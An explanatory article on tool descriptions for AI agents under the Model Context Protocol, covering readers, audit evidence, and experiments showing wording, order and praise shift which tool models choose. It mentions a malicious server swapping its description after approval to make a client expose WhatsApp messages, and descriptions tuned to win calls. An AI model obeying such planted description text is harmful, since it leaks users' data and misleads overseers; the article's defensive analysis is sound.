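# Tool descriptions for AI agents: one text read by the calling model and by the human reviewer

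## What a tool description is and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, sending an email or refunding a customer. The model acts by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that the software runs at the model's request. Whoever builds a tool also writes a tool description, a short text in plain language about what the tool does and when to use it. The model receives this description as part of a tool definition, which also contains the tool's name and an input schema (a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts, with their types). The model that receives the definition, known as the calling model, relies heavily on the description to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call and what arguments to use.

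People also read the same text. Staff at a tool catalogue may check it before they accept the tool, a user may glance at it before approving a call, and an investigator may go back to it after something goes wrong. Wording that steers the model well can still give these readers a wrong idea of what the tool does.

Many tools reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard launched in November 2024 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for communication among AI services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that fetches the tools' definitions from the server and passes them to the model.

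### One tool call, step by step

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a call that begins when a user asks for Apple's third-quarter 2025 income. The agent is connected to a server for Yahoo Finance data.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with the definitions of its tools, among them `get_financial_statement` and `get_historical_stock_prices`.
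2. The client puts these definitions into the model's context (the text the model works from), together with the user's question.
3. The model picks `get_financial_statement` and fills in two arguments: the ticker symbol AAPL and the statement type, a quarterly income statement. Its output at this point is only a structured request. Nothing has run yet.
4. The client checks the arguments, asks the user for consent if the action is sensitive, and sends a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns the income statements.
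5. The client hands the result to the model, which writes an answer or calls another tool.

The description gets its influence in step 2. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI injects tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, in a syntax it has trained the model on. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that Claude's programming interface likewise builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. A tool description written by a stranger can therefore end up in the same block of text as the developer's instructions. When there are many tools, the client may hold definitions back until the model searches for them. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 tools.

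The server's code normally doesn't enter the context. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives only the schema that the developer provided and the result that the developer's software returned. A coding agent with access to the server's files could, however, read the code. Anthropic has also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with a few of its own tool designs, such as the one for shell commands, so for those the model has more than the text to go on. For an ordinary third-party tool, it has the definition, whatever it learned about similar products in training, and the results of any earlier calls. If the description is false, the model may have no way to find out before the call.

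### The readers and their questions

Official definitions of the description field disagree about its audience. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines it as a "human-readable description of functionality". The previous revision's schema, Model Context Protocol (2025), uses nearly the same phrase but adds that clients can use the text as a kind of "hint" to improve the model's understanding. OpenAI defines the field as details on when and how to use the function, which is advice to whoever calls the tool. But the MCP maintainers also treat the model as a reader when they advise the author of a shopping-basket tool to put the basket's expiry time in the description so that the model can see it.

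The calling model must decide whether this tool, of those available, fits the request, and what to put in each argument. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model decides whether to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description.

A user asked to approve a call has to decide only whether it should go ahead now. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person should always be able to refuse a call, and the client should show that person the arguments before sending them. But the specification doesn't prescribe an interface design, so the user may well see only the tool's title and a few arguments, not its description.

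A directory reviewer works for a company that runs a directory, which is a public catalogue of approved tools. The reviewer checks whether a tool's description is accurate and whether the tool follows the directory's admission rules. The decision has to work for every future user, and the reviewer usually makes it before any of them has called the tool.

After an incident, the auditor wants to know what the tool's author had told the model and the users on the day of the call. The date matters because servers can change their tools over time. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without anyone approving the change. It cites a demonstration against WhatsApp users in which a malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then swapped it after its second use for one that manipulated the client into exposing the user's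 messages. An auditor who checked only the version from installation would have missed the attack.

Programs now do some of this reading too. Hasan and colleagues built an automated reviewer in which three language models score a description from 1 to 5 on each of six components. It reports a defect when the mean score for a component is below 3, and it found at least one defect in 97.1% of 856 descriptions. The reviewer checks for completeness and clarity but does not compare the text with the code, so a well-written false description could pass. Because it relies on language models, an instruction in the description could in principle also change the scores.

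### Specification and instruction in one text

Hasan and colleagues argue that a tool description is both a specification and an instruction. It sets out the tool's expected behaviour and the constraints on its arguments, as a software requirement does, and it shapes the model's reasoning and choice, as a prompt does. Of the six components, they assign purpose, limitations, explanations of parameters, and examples to the specification. They assign usage guidance (when and how to call the tool, and when not to) and the length and completeness of the text to the instruction.

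This distinction affects what a reviewer can check against the code. "Returns prices in US dollars" is false if the code returns euros. "Use this tool for any question about prices" is advice with no counterpart in the code, so a reviewer can object that it is too broad or unwise but cannot show that it is untrue.

Some sentences in a tool description both specify the tool and instruct the model. Hasan and colleagues motivate their study with a scenario in which a finance agent keeps fetching several years of share prices when users ask about a single month. The tool's description mentions "start and end" without giving them as named arguments or stating a date format, so the model uses a broad preset period. When the team switches to a version with explicit `start_date` and `end_date` arguments and a format for each, the model starts to request only the days it needs. The changes to the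 text are all specification, but they redirect the model as an instruction would. Any sentence may work as an instruction to the calling model, whatever its author intended. A human reader, by contrast, may mistake usage guidance for a fact about the code.

A description that teaches someone to use a tool may not tell an auditor enough to judge it. OpenAI recommends an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only what the model receives. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises describing a tool as one would to a new hire, and reports that the tools that suit agents best are also easy for people to grasp. This gives tool builders some reason to think that one text can serve every reader. The advice is good for writing to a person who will operate the tool, as the intern and the new hire would, in the model's position. But an intern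 can issue refunds correctly without knowing whose account the money leaves or whether anyone can get it back, and an auditor needs to know both to judge the tool.

OpenAI also tells developers to use the system prompt to describe when to use each function and when not to. If they do, a reviewer who reads only the function's description misses some of the instructions the model gets about using it.

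### What a description can prove

Audit evidence is a record that lets someone establish later what a tool's author said the tool would do, what it did, and why the model called it. A description is direct evidence of what the author said, but only if someone kept the version in use at the time.

A tool description cannot establish what the tool did, so an auditor needs a log. The MCP maintainers recommend that clients log tool usage for audit purposes, but they leave the detailed requirements to implementers. As a result, according to the NSA, many implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data. The agency wants a record of every call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result (a fingerprint that exposes later tampering). OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for software monitoring data, has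 a field for the chat history that the model received, including the arguments of earlier calls and the tools' replies. Even a log like this holds only the server's reply as evidence of a call's outcome, so if a tool reports "refund issued", the auditor still has to check the bank account.

The description is only partial evidence of why the model made the call. It was in the context when the model chose, but so were the user's request, the system prompt and the descriptions of competing tools. A tool's author can add a parameter in which the model gives its reason. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends requesting a short explanation or supporting evidence there rather than step-by-step reasoning, because asking for the latter may trigger a refusal. The explanation is worth keeping, but it may not be reliable, as others have noted.

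Anthropic warns that what agents omit from their feedback can matter more than what they include. A more reliable method is to change only the description's wording and see whether the model still calls the tool.

### An invented example: refund_order

The tool in this example is invented. Suppose that an online shop gives its customer-service agent a tool with the name `refund_order`, alongside the sibling tools `cancel_order`, `replace_item` and `get_order`. An author who cared only about the model's choice might write this model-facing text:

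> Refunds a paid order, in full or in part. Use it when a customer wants money back for an order that has shipped. If the order has not shipped, call cancel_order instead. If the item arrived damaged and the customer would accept a new one, prefer replace_item. Call get_order first to find the order number. Give the amount in cents. Once the customer has confirmed the amount, go ahead without asking again.

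An author with only the auditor in mind might write this human-facing text:

> This tool moves money from the shop's merchant account to the card that paid for the order. The server rejects any refund above $200, and any that would take a customer's refunds above $500 in one day. Nobody can reverse a refund once the payment processor accepts it. The tool reads the customer's name, email address and order history. The owner is the payments team, and this text last changed on 4 March 2026.

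| Sentence | Whom it serves | How it might mislead the other reader |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a paid order | Both | No obvious risk |
| Do not use it for an order that has not shipped | Model | The auditor may assume that the server blocks such refunds |
| Prefer replace_item for damaged goods | Model | The auditor may mistake the author's advice for company policy |
| Give the amount in cents | Both: the auditor needs it to read the log | No obvious risk |
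| Once the customer has confirmed, go ahead | Model | The auditor may assume that a confirmation precedes every refund |
| Moves money from the merchant account to the card | Auditor, and the model to a lesser degree | No obvious risk |
| The server rejects any refund above $200 | Both | The model may split a $350 refund into two calls |
| Nobody can reverse a refund | Both | The model may avoid refunds that the customer is due |
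| Reads name, email address and order history | Auditor | The model may call the tool to look up a customer |
| Owner and date | Auditor | The model may send customers to the payments team |

The last column is informed guesswork, and only a test on a particular model would show how often that model makes these mistakes. The auditor's likely errors are easier to predict. "Do not use it for an order that has not shipped" and "the server rejects any refund above $200" both look like limits, but only the $200 limit holds if the model ignores the text. An author can reduce the confusion by writing "the server rejects" only where the code rejects the request. MCP also has annotations, which are optional structured fields that can, for instance, mark a tool as destructive. A client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

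The shop could join the two texts into one description of about 140 words. But OpenAI counts tool definitions as input tokens, the units of text it bills for, and suggests shorter descriptions to developers who run into token limits. The model may process the line about the payments team thousands of times a day, while an auditor may need it once a year, so a developer trimming the text has good reason to cut that line first.

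## Experiments in which wording alone changed the model's choice

In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a tool description's wording affects a model's choice. They offered each of 17 models two tools that did the same job, reworded one description and counted the calls. The paper's first version, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), covered ten models.

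### Two tools with the same function

Faghih and colleagues took their test cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of how well models call functions. In its simplest cases, the model gets one request and one tool that can fulfil it. The researchers added a second tool with the same interface and an edited description. They ran each case twice, once with the edited tool first and once with the original first.

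Faghih and colleagues score each tool by its correct usage rate, the share of test cases in which the model calls that tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. They also report a correct rate, the share of cases in which the model handles the request correctly, whichever tool it uses.

Running both orders was essential. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, correctly used the first tool in the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. A test that compared two wordings in only one order could mistakenly attribute that gap to the text. Averaged over both orders, two tools with identical descriptions would each score about 47%, so a clear departure from a 1 to 1 ratio comes from the edit. The tools' names can also distort such a test. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolTweak* that two identical tools whose names differed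 only in a final 1 or 2 had very different selection rates, perhaps because the numbers suggest a ranking.

Assertive wording had the largest effect of any single edit, with GPT-4.1 using the edited tool over seven times as often as the original. The version that Sneh and colleagues reused describes the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and includes an instruction to call it whenever possible. This wording gives usage guidance but no information about what the tool does.

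More sober statements also worked. Calling a tool "actively maintained" gave it an advantage of 4.28 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and 1.76 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. "Developed by Google" gave an advantage of 1.43 to 1 with GPT-4.1, while Qwen split its calls about evenly. Faghih and colleagues also tried usage examples, numerical claims, longer and shorter texts, changes of tone and other languages, but they do not list usage examples among the edits with the largest effects. With several edits combined, both models used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

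The maintenance claim outweighed GPT-4.1's preference for the first tool. The model chose the edited tool 4.28 times as often as the other. If the two tools' rates still added up to about 94%, as they did with identical texts, it chose the edited tool about 76% of the time, averaged over the two orders. Even if it always chose the edited tool when that tool came first, it must then have chosen it more than half the time when it came second, compared with 13.6% for a tool in second place without the claim.

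In the wider comparison, Faghih and colleagues tested the strongest edits against one another. Assertive wording and the combined edit were the most effective across the 17 models, and maintenance claims worked especially well on proprietary models. Larger models and models that reason at length before answering were still susceptible. The most sensitive of the ten models in the first version was o4-mini, a reasoning model.

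The edits hardly changed the correct rate, because either tool could do the job. They moved usage from one provider to another, which matters to providers who charge per call but not to a user who only wants the answer. Testing whether wording can also make the model fail requires two tools of unequal ability.

### Facts that an auditor wants and that also win calls

Faghih and colleagues did not study human reviewers, so the following is an inference from their data. An auditor has good reason to ask who developed a tool and whether anyone still maintains it, so a description that includes this information is better audit evidence than one that omits it. But both kinds of information shifted GPT-4.1's choice even though the tool did the same thing, so a reviewer cannot treat them as neutral facts. A directory that bans promotional wording would presumably remove "the most effective function",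 but "actively maintained" looks like an ordinary fact and might well pass.

In the experiment, the claim that a tool was maintained won calls although nothing supported it. The model's preference may be sensible, since a programmer choosing between two equivalent libraries would also take the maintained one. But the model usually can't check the date of the last update, as a programmer can, and has only the sentence in the description. Any provider can easily add that sentence, and an honest rival who leaves it out loses calls for a reason unrelated to the tool's quality.

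The invented auditor's text for `refund_order` names the payments team as the tool's owner and gives the date of the last change. If the shop had two refund tools and only one description included that line, the model might choose that tool more often, although nobody has tested that wording. With only one refund tool, the line couldn't draw calls away from a competing one.

### Newer models and unequal tools

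GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is now an old model. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a replication on newer models. Its main study used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, ran every pair of tools in both orders, and required the model to call exactly one tool.

Wang built the descriptions from interchangeable blocks and added praise to one of the descriptions. The praise came in four kinds: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity, endorsement by unnamed experts, and promises of delighted users. A script checked that no phrase contained numbers, units or words about capabilities. All four kinds together raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Superlatives alone raised it by 31 points with nano and 39 with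 mini. Expert endorsement, the closest of the four to a named developer, raised it by 24 points with mini but only 7 with nano, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wang also gave some tools a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast grid. The models chose these tools about as often as tools described with a single superlative. Replacing "world-class" with a checkable figure therefore gives a reviewer much better evidence, but it doesn't lead these models to call the tool more often.

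The order effect also persisted. With identical listings, the first tool's share was 72 percentage points higher than the second's in both models, compared with about 67 points for GPT-4.1 in the older experiment. In Wang's exploratory tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. Of five models, it also responded least to sales copy, but it still chose the sales-heavy listing in 68% of trials, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 95%.

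Wang then made the praised tool unfit for the task. When the unfit tool covered the wrong region or language, neither OpenAI model ever chose it, with or without praise. But when its numerical limit was too small for the request, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. In one set of trials, the file was 300 MB, and the praised tool accepted at most 5 MB while its rival accepted 2 GB. Nano chose the unfit tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. When the request was to email 120 people and the praised tool allowed only three recipients, nano never chose that tool without praise but chose it 20% of the time with praise. Wang suggests that the model did worse when it had to convert units or when the shortfall was small, but six applications are too few to settle the cause.

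Wording can therefore make an agent fail, at least a small one. The split by type of limit comes from an analysis that Wang added after seeing the data. The main results remain provisional until blind ratings of the praise phrases are complete. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well read a file-size limit more reliably, but Faghih and colleagues' results for larger models give little reason to assume that the strongest ones ignore praise when the tools are equal.

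Accurate wording can shift the choice too. In a separate study, *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ten groups of five real MCP servers with equivalent functions. In each group they rewrote one server's description to make it accurate, complete and concise, and left the other four unchanged. GPT-4o-mini, which is even older than GPT-4.1, chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests. It did so most often for short, vague requests (78%) and less often for detailed ones (68%).

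The 20% baseline is the share that a random choice among five would give, not the share the same servers had before the rewrite, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. A high share of calls is not evidence of manipulation. When one tool gets most of the calls, an auditor has to read the descriptions to learn whether the model chose it because its description praised it or because no other description explained what its tool does.

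### Choices that the text does not settle

Wording explains less of the choice among real tools than these experiments might suggest. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten groups of five real, interchangeable tools, with 100 requests for each group. They rotated the list so that every tool came first once per request. Then they measured how far each model's choices departed from an even split:

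$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Here *K* is the number of tools and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the share of choices that went to tool *i*. The score is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. With five tools, a model that always picked the same one would score 0.8. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so they all clearly favoured some tools, and most favoured the same ones.

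The best predictor of a tool's share of calls was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording had little consistent influence. This is compatible with the results above because it is a correlation across 50 existing descriptions, whereas Faghih and colleagues, like Wang, added praise to one description and held the rest constant. Added praise can win a tool many calls and still explain few of the differences among real tools, which vary in many other ways. A simple statistical model with seven features of the tools, including the match with the request, description length and promotional wording, accounted for less than 40% of the variation.

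Some of the remainder may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on text full of references to one language-detection tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the model saw the same description when choosing. A reviewer who reads only the descriptions cannot spot such a preference.

In all these experiments the model had several suitable tools to choose from. An agent can often do its task without a tool, and then even an explicit instruction to use one may fail. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, tested CodeCompass, an MCP server that shows a coding agent which files in a program depend on one another. The agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on 30 programming tasks in a web application of about 40 source files, each task up to three times. In one condition it had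 only its built-in search and editing tools, in another it also got a list of files ranked by keyword, and in the third it had CodeCompass.

The prompt in the CodeCompass condition told the agent to call the tool `get_architectural_context` before it edited anything. The tool's description also advised using it "before editing any file". In 51 of 88 trials (58%), the agent never called it.

| Type of task | Trials in which the agent called the tool |
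|---|---|
| A keyword search finds the necessary files | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| Chains of imports lead to the necessary files | 0 of 30 (0%) |
| The necessary files share no vocabulary with the task | 31 of 31 (100%) |

Paipuru thinks the agent skipped the tool when ordinary search seemed good enough. On the first two types of task, agents without CodeCompass still opened about 80% to 90% of the necessary files, so an extra call may not have looked worthwhile. This explanation fits the pattern, but Paipuru inferred it from behaviour and did not test it directly. It also doesn't explain how an agent would recognise a task with hidden dependencies, since it can't easily know about them at the start.

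The 100% is partly due to a change in the prompt. After early trials on the hidden-dependency tasks, Paipuru moved the instruction into a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, and use of the tool rose from 30 of 35 trials (86%) to 31 of 31. But even before that change, the model used the tool in most of these trials, while it never used it on the import-chain tasks. The tool's description was the same throughout, so it can't explain that difference.

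When the agent called CodeCompass, it opened 99.5% of the necessary files on average, against 80.2% when it didn't. This gap overstates the tool's effect, since 31 of the 37 trials with a call came from a single type of task. A fairer comparison uses only the hidden-dependency tasks, where agents with CodeCompass opened 99.4% of the necessary files and agents with only the built-in tools opened 76.2%.

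Paipuru did not vary the description, so a better one might have raised the figures. All the trials used one model and one program. Even so, a reviewer who took "use this before editing any file" as a fact about the agent's behaviour would have been wrong in most of these trials. Paipuru recommends that developers force the first call through software settings instead of relying on the prompt.

### Neutral paraphrasing and other remedies

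Sneh and colleagues showed that a provider can tune a tool's text so that models select it more often, in one case raising its selection rate from about 20% to over 80%. They then tested a remedy in which the calling model rewrites every description in an objective style and chooses from the rewritten versions. They tried this on the tuned texts and on a fixed set of stock claims adapted from Faghih and colleagues: that the tool is the most effective one, is trusted by OpenAI, is actively maintained and has over 100,000 users. With five tools to choose from, a random choice would select each one 20% of the time.

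| Model | Stock claims | Stock claims, paraphrased | Tuned text | Tuned text, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.6% | 30.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% | 21.3% | 48.6% | 30.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.4% | 37.5% | 73.6% | 63.3% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.2% | 32.7% | 45.9% | 34.3% |

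Paraphrasing removed most of the advantage of the stock claims, and almost all of it in three models. It was less effective against tuned text, possibly because the tuning had also changed the tools' names, which paraphrasing left alone. Another possible reason is that rewriting in an objective style wouldn't necessarily remove a claim such as "actively maintained", which is already objective in form.

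The remedy also creates a problem for auditors, because the model now acts on a paraphrase that no directory reviewer has approved. An investigator therefore needs both the paraphrase and the original. Sneh and colleagues measured which tools the models chose, so their results would not show if a paraphrase had left out a spending limit from the original.

Wang tested remedies that leave the provider's facts intact. Nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials when the listings combined praise and numerical limits in prose, 84% when the prose contained no praise, and 88% when the listings also stated the limits in separate fields. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the praise. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. A warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners had a clear effect only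 on Claude, where it cut the share by 12 points.

Faghih and colleagues propose choosing tools by how they have performed for earlier users, since a description doesn't necessarily reflect what the tool does. Blankenstein and colleagues have a small model read the descriptions only to decide which tools can handle the request, and the software then picks one of those at random. Of the tools the small model selected, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. A clear description still helps the provider under this method, because the small model may leave out a tool whose purpose is unclear, but praise can't improve a tool's chances once it is in the random draw.

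## Rewriting descriptions to satisfy a quality rubric

In the selection experiments, descriptions were edited to win calls. An author may also edit a description because someone checks it against a list of requirements, and the model then has to work from whatever text passes the check. Hasan and colleagues come closest to measuring how this affects an agent. They graded descriptions on a rubric, rewrote them to score well, and had agents attempt tasks with the new texts. Their graders were language models, so the study did not test review by humans.

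### What the rubric rewards

The 856 descriptions came from 103 MCP servers. The 97.1% defect rate counts every description with at least one weak component. Limitations were the most common gap (89.8% of descriptions), followed by usage guidance (89.3%), explanations of parameters (84.3%), length and completeness (79.1%), examples (77.9%) and purpose (56.0%). Servers from companies such as GitHub and PayPal did not score significantly better than those from volunteers.

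The rubric favours long descriptions. A single phrase earns 1 out of 5 for length, and four or more substantive sentences earn 5. One low-scoring description, for PayPal's `create_invoice`, reads "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A human reviewer would probably object to it too, since it leaves out whether the tool also sends the invoice. But a model that has the tool's name and input schema might use the tool without trouble. A description that the rubric counts as defective may therefore not make an agent fail.

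Long checklists tend to produce high defect rates. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) applied 26 criteria to the instruction files that agents load for particular kinds of work, and over 99% of the files failed at least one.

The three grading models agreed fairly well. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.62 for examples to 0.90 for parameters. Hasan and colleagues chose models over human graders because models are the ones that act on the descriptions. This choice is reasonable for a study of agents, but it leaves open whether a directory reviewer would give the same scores.

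### How the rewriting worked

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, used the rubric to draft each new description from the old one and the input schema. The researchers then ran the tools on tasks they had made up. Each tool had at least one task that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing. GPT-4.1-mini then used its draft and the logs of these runs to write a description with five parts: purpose, usage guidance, limitations, explanations of parameters, and examples.

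After the rewrite, median scores rose from between 1 and 2 to about 5 on every component. The increase was almost guaranteed, because GPT-4.1-mini was given the rubric when it rewrote the descriptions and was also one of the three graders.

The logs probably helped the agents more than the scores did. One of the made-up tasks was to find a share price on a single day, and the tool returned nothing because it needs different start and end dates. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had already identified this mistake as a common cause of failure in the benchmark that Hasan and colleagues later used. The rewritten description includes an instruction to set the end date one day later. An author who filled in the rubric without running the tool might never have learned this, so the descriptions tested in the study had better information about the tool as well as higher rubric scores.

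### Success rates, counted in tasks

MCP-Universe has 231 tasks in six domains. An agent succeeds at a task only if its result passes all of the task's automated checks. Hasan and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 with only the rewritten descriptions. They took the results for the original descriptions from Luo and colleagues because repeating those runs would have cost too much. They ran a fourth model, Qwen3-Next, with both the original and the rewritten descriptions, but left the examples and parameter explanations out of the rewritten ones because including them would have exceeded the model's context window.

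The study reports that task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points and the average share of checks passed rose by 15.12%. The number of steps per task also rose by 67.46%, and results got worse for four of the 24 combinations of model and domain.

The 5.85 is the median of four overall gains, one for each model: 11.26 points for GPT-4.1, 6.06 for Qwen3-Coder, 5.63 for Qwen3-Next and 0.57 for GLM-4.5. Across the 23 combinations that ran to completion, the median gain is only 2.57 points. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of tasks in each domain gives the following counts of tasks solved before and after the rewrite:

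| Domain (number of tasks) | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Coder | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (40) | 16 → 23 | 20 → 29 | 20 → 27 | 20 → 26 |
| Repository management (33) | 2 → 7 | 1 → 6 | 3 → no result | 6 → 6 |
| 3D design (19) | 5 → 6 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 2 |
| Location and navigation (45) | 4 → 14 | 4 → 7 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 |
| Browser automation (39) | 9 → 10 | 10 → 9 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 5 |
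| Web search (55) | 6 → 6 | 6 → 5 | 15 → 10 | 0 → 4 |

One entry corrects an apparent misprint. Hasan and colleagues give Qwen3-Coder's original success rate in finance as 40%, but Luo and colleagues reported 50%, and only 50% fits the overall rate of 19.91% in both papers. The largest gain in Hasan and colleagues' study is therefore 22.5 points, not 32.5. The correction doesn't affect the headline median.

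### The four regressions

Three of the four regressions are only one task each, all with Qwen3-Coder: one of 19 tasks in 3D design, one of 39 in browser automation and one of 55 in web search. Agents' results vary from run to run, so a difference of one task is no evidence that the new text did harm.

GLM-4.5's fall from 15 to 10 web-search tasks is larger, but if the two runs are treated as independent samples, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Hasan and colleagues also changed the search server between the runs, because the one Luo and colleagues used allowed only 250 free queries a month. They acknowledge that this may have affected the web-search results, which include two of the four regressions.

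Later runs give some reason to suspect the setup more than the wording. GLM-4.5 attempted the web-search tasks with five shorter versions of the rewritten text and solved between 6 and 10 with each, well below the published 15, whatever the version contained. However, GLM-4.5 never ran with the original descriptions on the new search server, so the cause remains uncertain.

Almost no evidence remains for the claim that rewriting made agents worse in a sixth of cases. The only model tested under the same conditions before and after rewriting did no worse in any domain. This doesn't prove that rewriting is harmless, because a real loss of one or two tasks in a domain would be too small to detect at this scale.

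The comparisons with published baselines also weaken the evidence for the gains, but some gains are hard to dismiss. Each of the four models solved six to nine more finance tasks. Qwen3-Next solved 49 of the 231 tasks overall, up from 36, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). Hasan and colleagues report this p-value for the 5.85-point median, but it can only apply to Qwen3-Next's 5.63-point gain, because the other models have no task-by-task results for the old text. Nearly half of Qwen3-Next's net gain came from finance, where the rewriting had uncovered the problem with dates.

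The evidence for a rise in steps is even weaker. Luo and colleagues averaged steps over successful tasks only, while Hasan and colleagues define their average over all tasks. Failed attempts can continue until they reach the benchmark's limit, so the difference in definition alone could make steps appear to increase. Qwen3-Next is the only model with both figures from the same researchers, and its average fell from 9.46 steps to 6.97. It was given the shorter rewrite, so this result doesn't show how the full text would have affected the step count.

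### The limitations passage

Hasan and colleagues next tested parts of the rewritten text, using software that swaps descriptions while the agent runs. They chose five combinations of model and domain, three in which the full rewrite had helped and two in which results had fallen. The table again converts their percentages into tasks solved:

| Parts of the text | Finance, GPT-4.1 (40) | Location, GPT-4.1 (45) | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder (33) | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder (19) | Web search, GLM-4.5 (55) |
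|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All except examples | 22 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Purpose and usage guidance | 27 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Purpose and limitations | 19 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Purpose and examples | 25 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Purpose and parameters | 16 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

In finance, GPT-4.1 succeeded at 67.5% of tasks when the tool descriptions contained only the purpose and usage guidance, compared with 57.5% with the full descriptions. Hasan and colleagues looked for the reason in the description of the share-price tool. Its usage guidance contains the advice about the end date, and its limitations section includes the remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". They think vague statements like this made the model less certain and diluted the useful advice.

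A reviewer most wants a description to state the tool's limitations, such as how much it can spend, which of its actions can't be undone, and which data it leaves out. If stating limitations generally made agents perform worse, authors would have to choose between informing the reviewer and helping the agent.

The data don't support such a general conflict. The gap in finance is four tasks out of 40, and Hasan and colleagues found no significant difference among the full text, the best shorter text and the text without examples (p > 0.20). In the other four columns, purpose with limitations did at least as well as purpose with usage guidance. Choosing the best shorter version in each column gives 61 solved tasks out of 192, against 57 for the full text, but the 61 is inflated because the versions were chosen after seeing the results.

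The explanation comes from reading one tool's description after the result was known. No run added only the limitations section to the purpose and usage guidance. The version without examples solved five fewer tasks than the best one, but it included both parameter explanations and limitations, so the difference could be due to either of them or to chance.

The sentence about disambiguation wouldn't help a reviewer either, because it leaves the reader to resolve a contradiction in the tool's documentation. Someone could check whether the tool returns prices within the day and write down the answer, which would help both the model and the reviewer more than deleting the section.

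Legal review could plausibly produce the same kind of sentence. In the invented `refund_order` example, the auditor's text includes "The server rejects any refund above $200." A cautious legal department might soften this to "Refunds may be subject to limits." The new sentence is safe for the company, but the auditor loses the figure and the model can no longer predict whether a $350 refund will go through.

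### A rubric based on the code

Wang and colleagues, whose test of rewritten servers appeared among the selection experiments, built their rubric in *From Docs to Descriptions* by a different route. They collected 10,831 MCP servers and had GPT-4o-mini compare tool descriptions with the code behind them. The model grouped the problems it found, and the researchers matched the groups to established standards for software documentation. The result is a list of 18 defect types in four dimensions, shown here with the number of cases of each:

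| Dimension | Defect types |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning of a parameter (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behaviour (931), behaviour that does not exist (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool names (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572), no conditions for calling the tool (2,972), confusing conditions (1,583) |
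| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093), of parameters (1,285) or of parameter types (14), missing side effects (773) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repeated account of the function (154) |

This list suits an auditor better than the six components do because it covers undeclared behaviour and missing side effects, which a grader who sees only the description cannot detect. However, the counts are one small model's judgments, and the largest count is for names that several tools share, which is not a problem with how the descriptions are written.

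To measure the effect on selection, Wang and colleagues took ten kinds of server and had a language model write several descriptions of each from the same code. Each description handled one dimension well or badly, while the other dimensions were meant to stay constant. The tools had random identifiers so that their names couldn't influence the choice. GPT-4o-mini chose among the tools for 1,000 requests, each in a new session.

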